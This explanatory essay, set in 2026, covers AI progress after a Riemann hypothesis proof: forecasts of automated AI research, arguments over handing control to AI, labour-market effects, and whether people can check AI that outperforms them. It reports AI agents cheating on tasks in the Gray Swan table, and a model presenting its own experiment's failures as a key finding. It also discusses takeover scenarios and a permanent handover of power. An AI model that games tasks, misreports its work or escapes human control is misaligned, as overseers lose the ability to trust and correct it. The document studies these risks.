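Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, changed his mind about AI in September, after the Navier–Stokes result. Twenty years earlier, he recalls, he and many colleagues thought it wildly implausible that a self-improving AI would take over the world without warning. They said that AI agents would first break out of containment and AI would solve Millennium Problems, and that this would be the time to panic. Aaronson thinks both have now happened. He writes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself was wrong. He no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

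His main point is that it is dishonest to name a test in advance and then discard it once a machine passes. That is a fair criticism of people who keep revising their tests, but a test named in advance can still be a poor one, as Hofstadter's chess test was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, gives a reason to think the Riemann hypothesis is a better test. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says people had named it in advance, more than any other mathematical result, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. After earlier successes, one could still suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI." He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of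 uranium enriched to 15 percent. That is well short of weapons grade, but most of the enrichment work comes in the early stages, so the company could finish quickly.

The comparison works only if AI research resembles mathematics. It partly does, because developers can measure whether a new training method raises a model's scores. But measuring this takes time and expensive computing, and a higher score may not mean a better system.

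Few people expected the proof so soon. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put it in the 2040s, and a week before it appeared they still expected it around 2035. Tao had recently suggested 2050. Claude itself had given a 0.05 percent probability of a proof within the following 40 days.

In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) accepts that AI may soon make similar leaps in AI research but disagrees that the danger has grown. Snider considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act by itself across the real world. It would be luckier still if researchers could use such AI to make later systems safe, but no program can certify that a system has good aims the way Lean certifies a proof.

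### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tries to estimate how soon AI could take over its own development. It uses three milestones, two of which it defines by the choices a company would make:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
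- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The group's forecast dates moved earlier throughout 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date by which Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, gave even odds of an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported a small change in August, when even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, gave only even odds of it before 2029. The forecasts changed much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

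Their main reason is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (If the causes multiply, the calculation is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.) Their fastest forecast from August had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They then estimated SAR's arrival in several ways:

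| Method | Estimated arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that AI company staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in general capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
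| Use a simple model of AI improving its own software, by the researcher Tom Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of their own detailed model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several rows depend on similar evidence about AI companies' recent work. Under the detailed model, the present situation was also very unlikely, and Lifland and colleagues do not yet know why. AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2 (1.3^0.8) at the low end of METR's range, and about 2.4 at the high end. Even a large speed-up does not imply that AI can soon replace every researcher, since the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate. The forecasts still deserve weight, because they are precise enough for events to prove them wrong within about a year.

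### Danger or handover

People who accept that AI will outgrow human help disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers cannot precisely choose the goals an AI acquires in training. A superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals, they say, would have no reason to leave people what they need to live. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, points out that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, wants developers to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

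Others conclude that people should hand over control, or will have to. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a big AI laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he thought nobody could now stop it. He was more afraid that everyone would die. His view depends on a prediction about machines and also on a prediction that companies and governments won't agree to stop, though they still could.

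Scott Alexander defends choosing to hand control to AI. In a passage Teslo quotes, he writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Such an AI would want what people want and would know far better how to achieve it. Leaving people in charge is also dangerous, since they start wars and sometimes obey tyrants.

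Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and at what point most of humanity would have consented. The first question matters so much because a handover may be permanent. People could not take power back from a superintelligence that refused to return it, whereas a parliament can take back the powers it lends to a central bank.

Waiting would therefore often be worth some risk. Suppose people are 90 percent sure that an AI is benevolent, and another year of tests would raise the chance that they hand over to a benevolent one to 95 percent. If r is the risk that some other catastrophe happens during that year, waiting gives the better chance of a good outcome when

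(1 − r) × 0.95 > 0.90

which means that r must be below about 5.3 percent. Someone who expects a reckless rival to finish first will put r much higher, and may favour an early handover for that reason. But no known test could justify being 90 percent sure in the first place.

A few people welcome the end of human control whether or not AI would look after people. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), has argued since 2023 that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare without fear. Succession need not mean extinction, but Teslo has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Proof that an AI was dangerous to people would not change the minds of those who hold this view.

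### Where answers are hard to check

The best reply to the whole argument is that AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to work whose results are harder to check. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment when AI overtook them in arguably their hardest mental work. But the work people find hardest may not be the hardest for machines. Williams suggests that AI might solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little else, and notes that medicine has nothing like Lean or Mathlib.

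Tao had already named automatic checking as one of the conditions for fast progress, and simple arithmetic shows how much it can matter. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in one attempt out of a thousand. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance of ending up with one is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

Without a way to recognise the correct answer, the system would have to pick an attempt at random, and its chance of being right would still be 0.1 percent. A diplomat cannot try 5,000 versions of a treaty and keep the one that prevents a war, and a robot that practises surgery on patients harms them whenever it fails. The same problem arises in physics. In late November a researcher at Stanford and OpenAI posted an 83-page theory of quantum gravity he had developed with the model GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat reports that physicists are still contesting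 it, because no program can check it as Lean checks a proof.

Some forecasters who expect rapid progress accept part of this reply. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubles its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30 percent. But it predicts the largest near-term gains in software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

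People can measure results in forecasting and persuasion even without formal proofs, so AI's successes there fit Yudkowsky's claim that AI will become very good at whatever people can test. He worries that this will be enough, because AI that is superhuman at AI research might find ways to learn judgement or physical skills from much less feedback. Nobody has shown that it could, and political decisions would still lack a test that everyone accepts. If the reply is right, people will still be needed in such work for some time. The reply is less reassuring about danger, because it is also very hard to test whether an AI system has good aims, and developers could make the system much more capable before anyone knew.

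## Are AI's limits shrinking, and how much work still needs people?

AI's results in mathematics are a poor guide to how well it would do most jobs, because few jobs produce answers that can be checked automatically. A more informative test is to give AI the same work as paid professionals and ask people whether a client would accept the result.

### Paid projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had already completed, such as redesigning a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. The Decoder reports that the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. A typical project took a person 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare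 its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the AI's work at least as good.

AI agents' scores rose sixteenfold in 13 months. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3 percent in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

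Some of the rise came from better equipment, which employers can also buy. For the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. But two other models with similar equipment scored only 6.3 and 8.3 percent, so the model also mattered.

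Even at a success rate of 41.3 percent, agents did worse work than the professional on about 59 of every 100 projects. In July they succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, so their failures were hard to predict from a project's length. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a live video game, which a skilled person does quickly. A manager therefore cannot simply give AI the short jobs and keep the long ones for people.

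The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge, which it had tuned on older models, rated GPT-5.5 almost three times as highly as people did. In one project that helps explain the gap, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but AI judges still struggle to operate such software.

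Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do its employees' work by giving six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff, yet a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment that gave the models under study too little room to answer, so 22 percent of runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

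*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that no model, including the two newest, met the staff standard. But Epoch had already removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that task. When a model improves from meeting 20 percent of a task's requirements to 65 percent, someone still has to fix its work, but not once it meets 100 percent. Test scores can therefore rise for years without much effect on jobs, and the effect may then come quickly.

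Whole working days are harder still for most models. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models handled changing duties over nine simulated hours while following an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, but 13 of the models stayed below 20 percent. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. They are presumably also harder for a supervisor to spot.

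### Unfamiliar puzzles

Hubert Dreyfus doubted that neural networks would generalise to new situations as people do. ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability with small games that have no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1 percent.

By November, according to scores that Zvi Mowshowitz collected, Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had already reported 99.9 percent for an earlier model. MindStudio, a software company, explains that OpenAI's adapter lets the model keep its reasoning between steps, as OpenAI's commercial products normally do. The adapted score therefore shows what a customer could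 get, but it isn't fairly comparable with the scores of models that had to restart their reasoning at each step.

The ARC Prize team called the earlier result a step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games are small and have clear goals, unlike most jobs. Still, Dreyfus doubted that AI could solve exactly this kind of unfamiliar problem, and the models' scores rose from almost zero to near the top in eight months.

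### Being right every time

Work also still needs people because AI is inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model has to answer each variant correctly four times, for a total of sixteen correct answers in a row.

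The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of questions right on a single try, but they passed only 86 percent of groups on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4 percent. The test exaggerates how often models fail in general because it includes only questions that at least one model had got wrong.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only about 70 percent of groups (0.978^16), but it did much better because it kept failing the same few questions. An employer can plan around a consistent weakness after discovering it, but asking the same model the question again will not reveal it.

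People might not have passed more groups. Individual volunteers answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues did not test whether they could do so repeatedly. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures. Misreading an image accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers.

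Small error rates matter most in long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole, then

chance of finishing correctly = p^n

An AI agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will complete the task 90 percent of the time. A small improvement per step can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. An agent that still makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred can achieve the same improvement by noticing and repairing nine out of ten of its mistakes.

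METR measures this with time horizons. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, mostly on software tasks, and that the 80 percent horizon is roughly a quarter as long. METR estimated a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and only 27 minutes at 80 percent. If a fatal mistake had been equally likely in every minute of work, the 80 percent horizon would have been about an hour and a half, so the model must also have failed some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

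These estimates have become less precise as models have improved, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newer models. Its February 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent time horizon ranged from 6 to 98 hours. The Center for AI Safety found that time horizons do not work for the freelance projects, because a project's length did not predict failure.

How much work still needs people also depends on whether anyone can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, had 16 AI systems audit hospital records, for example to determine whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To show that the AI and clinicians together would reach 76 percent, the hospital would have to send clinicians 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases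 but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

### AI research

The need for people matters more in AI companies' own research than in most other work, because AI that could do this research might remove AI's other limits faster. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

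In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true, since AI may contribute a great deal to changes that people steer. The 88 percent figure counts changes that involved a person but doesn't measure how long the person spent on each, so writing one sentence of guidance would count the same as rewriting half the code.

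Choosing which experiments to run was one of the tasks that seemed likely to stay with people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5, a much later successor to Opus 4.5, designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same separate coding agent ran them all. On each problem, Opus 5.5 was compared with the best attempt among 24 experts. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

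Eight problems is a small sample, and someone else had chosen them. Choosing which problems to work on may be harder, and even well-chosen experiments take time and computing power. But the result weakens the idea that AI will do the routine work while people keep the work that needs good judgement. It also fits the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027.

### Able systems that cheat

Some of the need for people has nothing to do with weakness. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios:

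| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the less consistent ones, so ability and honesty may sometimes improve together. But they do not have to, since Gemini 4 Neon came third on that exam and cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra.

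Even a low rate of cheating adds up when an organisation runs many agents. At 4.1 percent per run, the chance of cheating in at least one of twenty independent runs is about 57 percent. Agents may cheat more or less often in ordinary work than in Gray Swan's scenarios. Either way, an employer who removed the human checker because the system had become good at its job would lose the person most likely to notice cheating.

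### The bottleneck argument

Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on each case, and AI takes over nine of them at no cost. The lawyer can now handle ten cases in the time that one used to take, but no more than ten, however fast or clever the AI becomes at its part. If h is the share of the job that stays human, then

highest possible output per worker = 1/h times the old output

The human part has become the bottleneck. Every case waits for the lawyer's hour, so that hour may become more valuable. Nevada's benefits agency shows the effect on a small scale, because the referee's review already takes longer than the tool's five-minute draft. A tool that drafted instantly would save only five more minutes.

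Whether workers keep their jobs also depends on demand. If people want ten times as many legal cases once each becomes cheaper, the same number of lawyers will be busy. If they want only twice as many, four in five lawyers will have nothing to do. The number of workers needed, compared with today, is h multiplied by the growth in demand:

| Share of the job that stays human | Highest output per worker | Workers needed if demand stays the same | Workers needed if demand grows tenfold |
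|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 50% of today's number | 5 times today's number |
| 10% | 10 times | 10% | the same number |
| 1% | 100 times | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1% |

The argument is therefore reassuring about jobs only while people still do a fairly large share of the work. Cutting that share from 50 to 10 percent can leave workers better off if demand grows enough. Cutting it from 10 to 1 percent requires another tenfold rise in demand, to a hundred times what it was when people did all the work, just to keep the same people employed. Few goods sell that much more when they get cheaper. High pay for the remaining human work also gives companies a strong reason to automate it, and when the share reaches zero, human labour no longer limits output.

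The work left to people doesn't always become more valuable, either. If AI makes many people good enough to do it, they compete on price. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of nearly 2.3 million contracts on Upwork, the freelance platform that supplied the Remote Labor Index's projects. After ChatGPT appeared, demand for the kinds of work most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent. Education, work history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one.

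The study ended in March 2026, when the best agents could still complete fewer than one in twenty of the index's projects to a professional standard. Clients can evidently buy less human work long before AI can do a whole project, perhaps because they use AI for the easier parts. But other freelancers have gained. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours.

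### Weak links, or no links at all

Economists disagree about how long such bottlenecks will last. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford University expect them to matter for decades. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they compare production to a chain whose weakest link determines its strength. If AI eliminated the cost of a task that accounts for 2 percent of the economy's costs, and the other 98 percent stayed the same, output would rise by only about 2 percent.

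Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines take over more and more tasks, including the search for new ideas, and fitted it to past American growth. Growth speeds up in the model, but slowly. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. Machines improve quickly at the tasks they have taken over, but slow improvement in the tasks left to people limits overall growth. The forecast is reliable only if past automation is a good guide to its future pace, which people who expect superintelligence deny.

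In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale University assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy could do without. In his model, AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work. People may still do some supplementary work, but growth comes from adding computing power.

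A simplified version shows what happens to workers' share of income. Let L be the number of workers, k the computing power needed to do one worker's job, and C the computing power available for work. Then

workers' share of income = kL / (C + kL)

In this model, workers receive 10 percent of income when computers can do nine times as much work as all people together, and 1 percent when computers can do 99 times as much. Wages do not have to fall, because total income is much larger and a worker earns what the replacement computing power would cost. But workers lose their bargaining power, because in the 99-times case a strike by all of them would reduce output by only 1 percent, which an owner could easily tolerate. The second step of the safeguard argument, that people stay necessary, fails in this model even though people still have jobs.

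Both models are consistent, and they differ mainly in whether an essential human task survives. Physical work is an obvious candidate for now. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks. The law could create another. If a ruling is valid only with a human signature, computing power can't replace the signature, which remains a bottleneck for as long as the legislature requires it. Otherwise, the question is whether, and how fast, the human share of work in real occupations keeps shrinking.

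### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better. He has since withdrawn the prediction. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025).

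The Mayo Clinic is richer than most hospitals, but radiology as a whole has also grown. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48 percent more than ten years earlier. In one study she cites, radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, talking to patients and supervising scans. If AI did all the interpreting and took up none of their time, each radiologist could handle at most about 1.6 times as many patients (1/0.64), and an ageing population that wants more scans can absorb much of that increase.

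Hinton treated one task as the whole job. The bottleneck argument explains his error well, though laws and insurers have also helped keep radiologists employed by requiring a doctor to sign the report. This evidence also comes from a time when hospitals mostly used narrow programs that each looked for one condition. A general system that could also advise other doctors would leave people a smaller share of the work.

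### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Driverless cars have already replaced the driver almost completely. When a car cannot interpret a scene, such as a police officer waving traffic around an accident, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and answers. The car keeps control of its steering and brakes throughout. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Its rival Cruise reported one for every 15 to 20 cars in 2023. Because the figures come from different companies, the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

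Waymo has 70 assistants at work for 3,000 cars, about 2 percent of the number of drivers those cars would otherwise need. This doesn't count the people who clean, charge and recover the cars, work that was also needed when cars had drivers. The assistants are still necessary. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but many first sent requests for an assistant to confirm this, and the requests arrived faster than people could answer them. Cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic.

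Waymo responded to the shortage of human help by changing its software so that cars would decide more confidently during a power cut and need less help. Engineers usually deal with bottlenecks this way. Seventy people who can halt a fleet have real power for now, but about half of them work for contractors in the Philippines and would be easy to replace if they refused to help.

### Call-centre staff

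Call centres seem to have little protection from AI, because the work consists of conversation and computer records and seldom requires a licence. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that global call-centre employment had fallen 5.3 percent from its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the call-centre workers who changed jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

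That is a small fall for an occupation so exposed to AI, and some of it may have other causes. In the Philippines, which does much of this work for foreign companies, the industry's association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Companies may be moving the remaining human work to cheaper countries while chatbots handle the simple calls. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, but a year later the company was hiring people again because service quality had suffered.

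Quality protects these jobs only if the company cares about it. A hospital that misses a tumour may face a lawsuit, but a company often loses nothing when a customer gives up on a chatbot. Even when customers need a person, the company does not need to provide one unless they can take their business elsewhere or regulators require it.

### Forecasts that were too low

On October 24, 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated AI, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

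Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, underestimated how well AI would do on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. He predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September.

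Anyone who predicts that AI will not overcome some limit for years should take this record seriously. But it covers only 18 months, and a run of forecasts that were too low can lead people to overcorrect. Test scores and revenue also don't measure AI's effect on jobs. Hinton correctly predicted great progress in AI but was wrong about radiologists, because he overestimated how much of their work was reading images.

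## Can people usefully check AI that outperforms them?

AI that does a job better than people still makes mistakes, so it seems sensible to have a person review its work. But reviewers also make mistakes, and sometimes they replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review makes the results more accurate only if

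e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors and spoils 5 percent of its correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, the most that Nevada's contract with Google allows, the reviewer fixes 5 outputs in every hundred and spoils 4.5, so accuracy rises by half a percentage point. If the AI is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the same reviewer fixes 0.5 and spoils about 5, so accuracy falls by about 4.5 points. The reviewer's skill is the same in both cases, but the second has fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. To improve accuracy there, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about one correct output in 200.

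The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. If each error the reviewer catches would have done ten times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces, review is still worthwhile, but only barely, when the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time. The formula also leaves out the chance that a reviewer will notice a system serving the wrong purpose, because such a system may make no errors by its owner's measures. Some laws require a reviewer regardless of the effect on accuracy.

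### People and AI deciding together

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. The most useful ones measure how well people and the AI each do alone and how well they do together. Synergy means the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. One example would be a person improving the work of an AI that outperforms them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better partner. The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, working together produced synergy, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. One team of experimenters had used the same set-up, and an equally accurate AI, for two different tasks:

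| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people lose the ability to correct an AI at about the time it overtakes them.

The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI and adds them to a running analysis. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report its results up to October 26: 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. An effect size is a single measured comparison, which they express as Hedges' g:

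g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread, and g includes a small correction for small samples. Suppose people working alone average 60 marks on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. The analysis found that people working with AI did better than people alone by g = 0.53, which would raise the average to 65.3. But the pairs did worse than the better partner alone, with g = −0.35. If the AI alone averaged 70 on that test, adding a person would lower the average to 66.5.

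The second figure is less certain than the first because few experiments tested the AI alone. It comes from 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, whose results varied widely, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced. If newer models are further ahead of people, the 2024 pattern suggests that adding a person would now reduce accuracy more. But the figure averages many kinds of teamwork, some of which may still work.

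Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, investigated why there is so little to gain from combining human and AI answers. They put questions on factual knowledge, long documents and deception to the model GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people, then used each side's stated confidence to decide whose answer to accept. The AI alone was right 68.9 percent of the time, a majority vote of people 49.9 percent, and the combination 69.3 percent. The 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of items, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would have reached only about 78 percent. The actual method fell far short of that because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

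Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's 37.7 percent. But most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. On questions the AI got wrong, their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

The participants were members of the public, and experts might have done better. The results on deception were also more encouraging. People and the AI both scored a little over 80 percent on one set of deceptive messages, but people noticed manipulation through social pressure, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. People may therefore be able to help with the kind of checking that matters most for preventing misuse, provided there is a way to identify which cases to show them.

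### Doctors who overrule the machine

Experts can also fail to benefit from an AI that is better than they are. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed the researcher Alex Moehring about an experiment in which over 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with the help of an image-recognition program. On average, seeing the program's assessments did not change their accuracy, even though the program alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them. The radiologists became more accurate when the program's predictions were confident and less accurate when its predictions were uncertain.

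Moehring blames two mistakes. The radiologists gave the program's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined. In a related experiment, fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that rated a statement 95 percent likely to be true, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Giving AI too little weight raises w in the formula, and people who fear that reviewers will accept everything a machine produces often overlook this problem.

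A randomised trial of a chatbot had a similar result. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in JAMA Network Open that 50 American doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors had not been trained to use GPT-4, so they may have asked it poor questions as well as rejected good answers. Written cases also leave out examining a patient and deciding what to ask.

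### Human-computer chess teams

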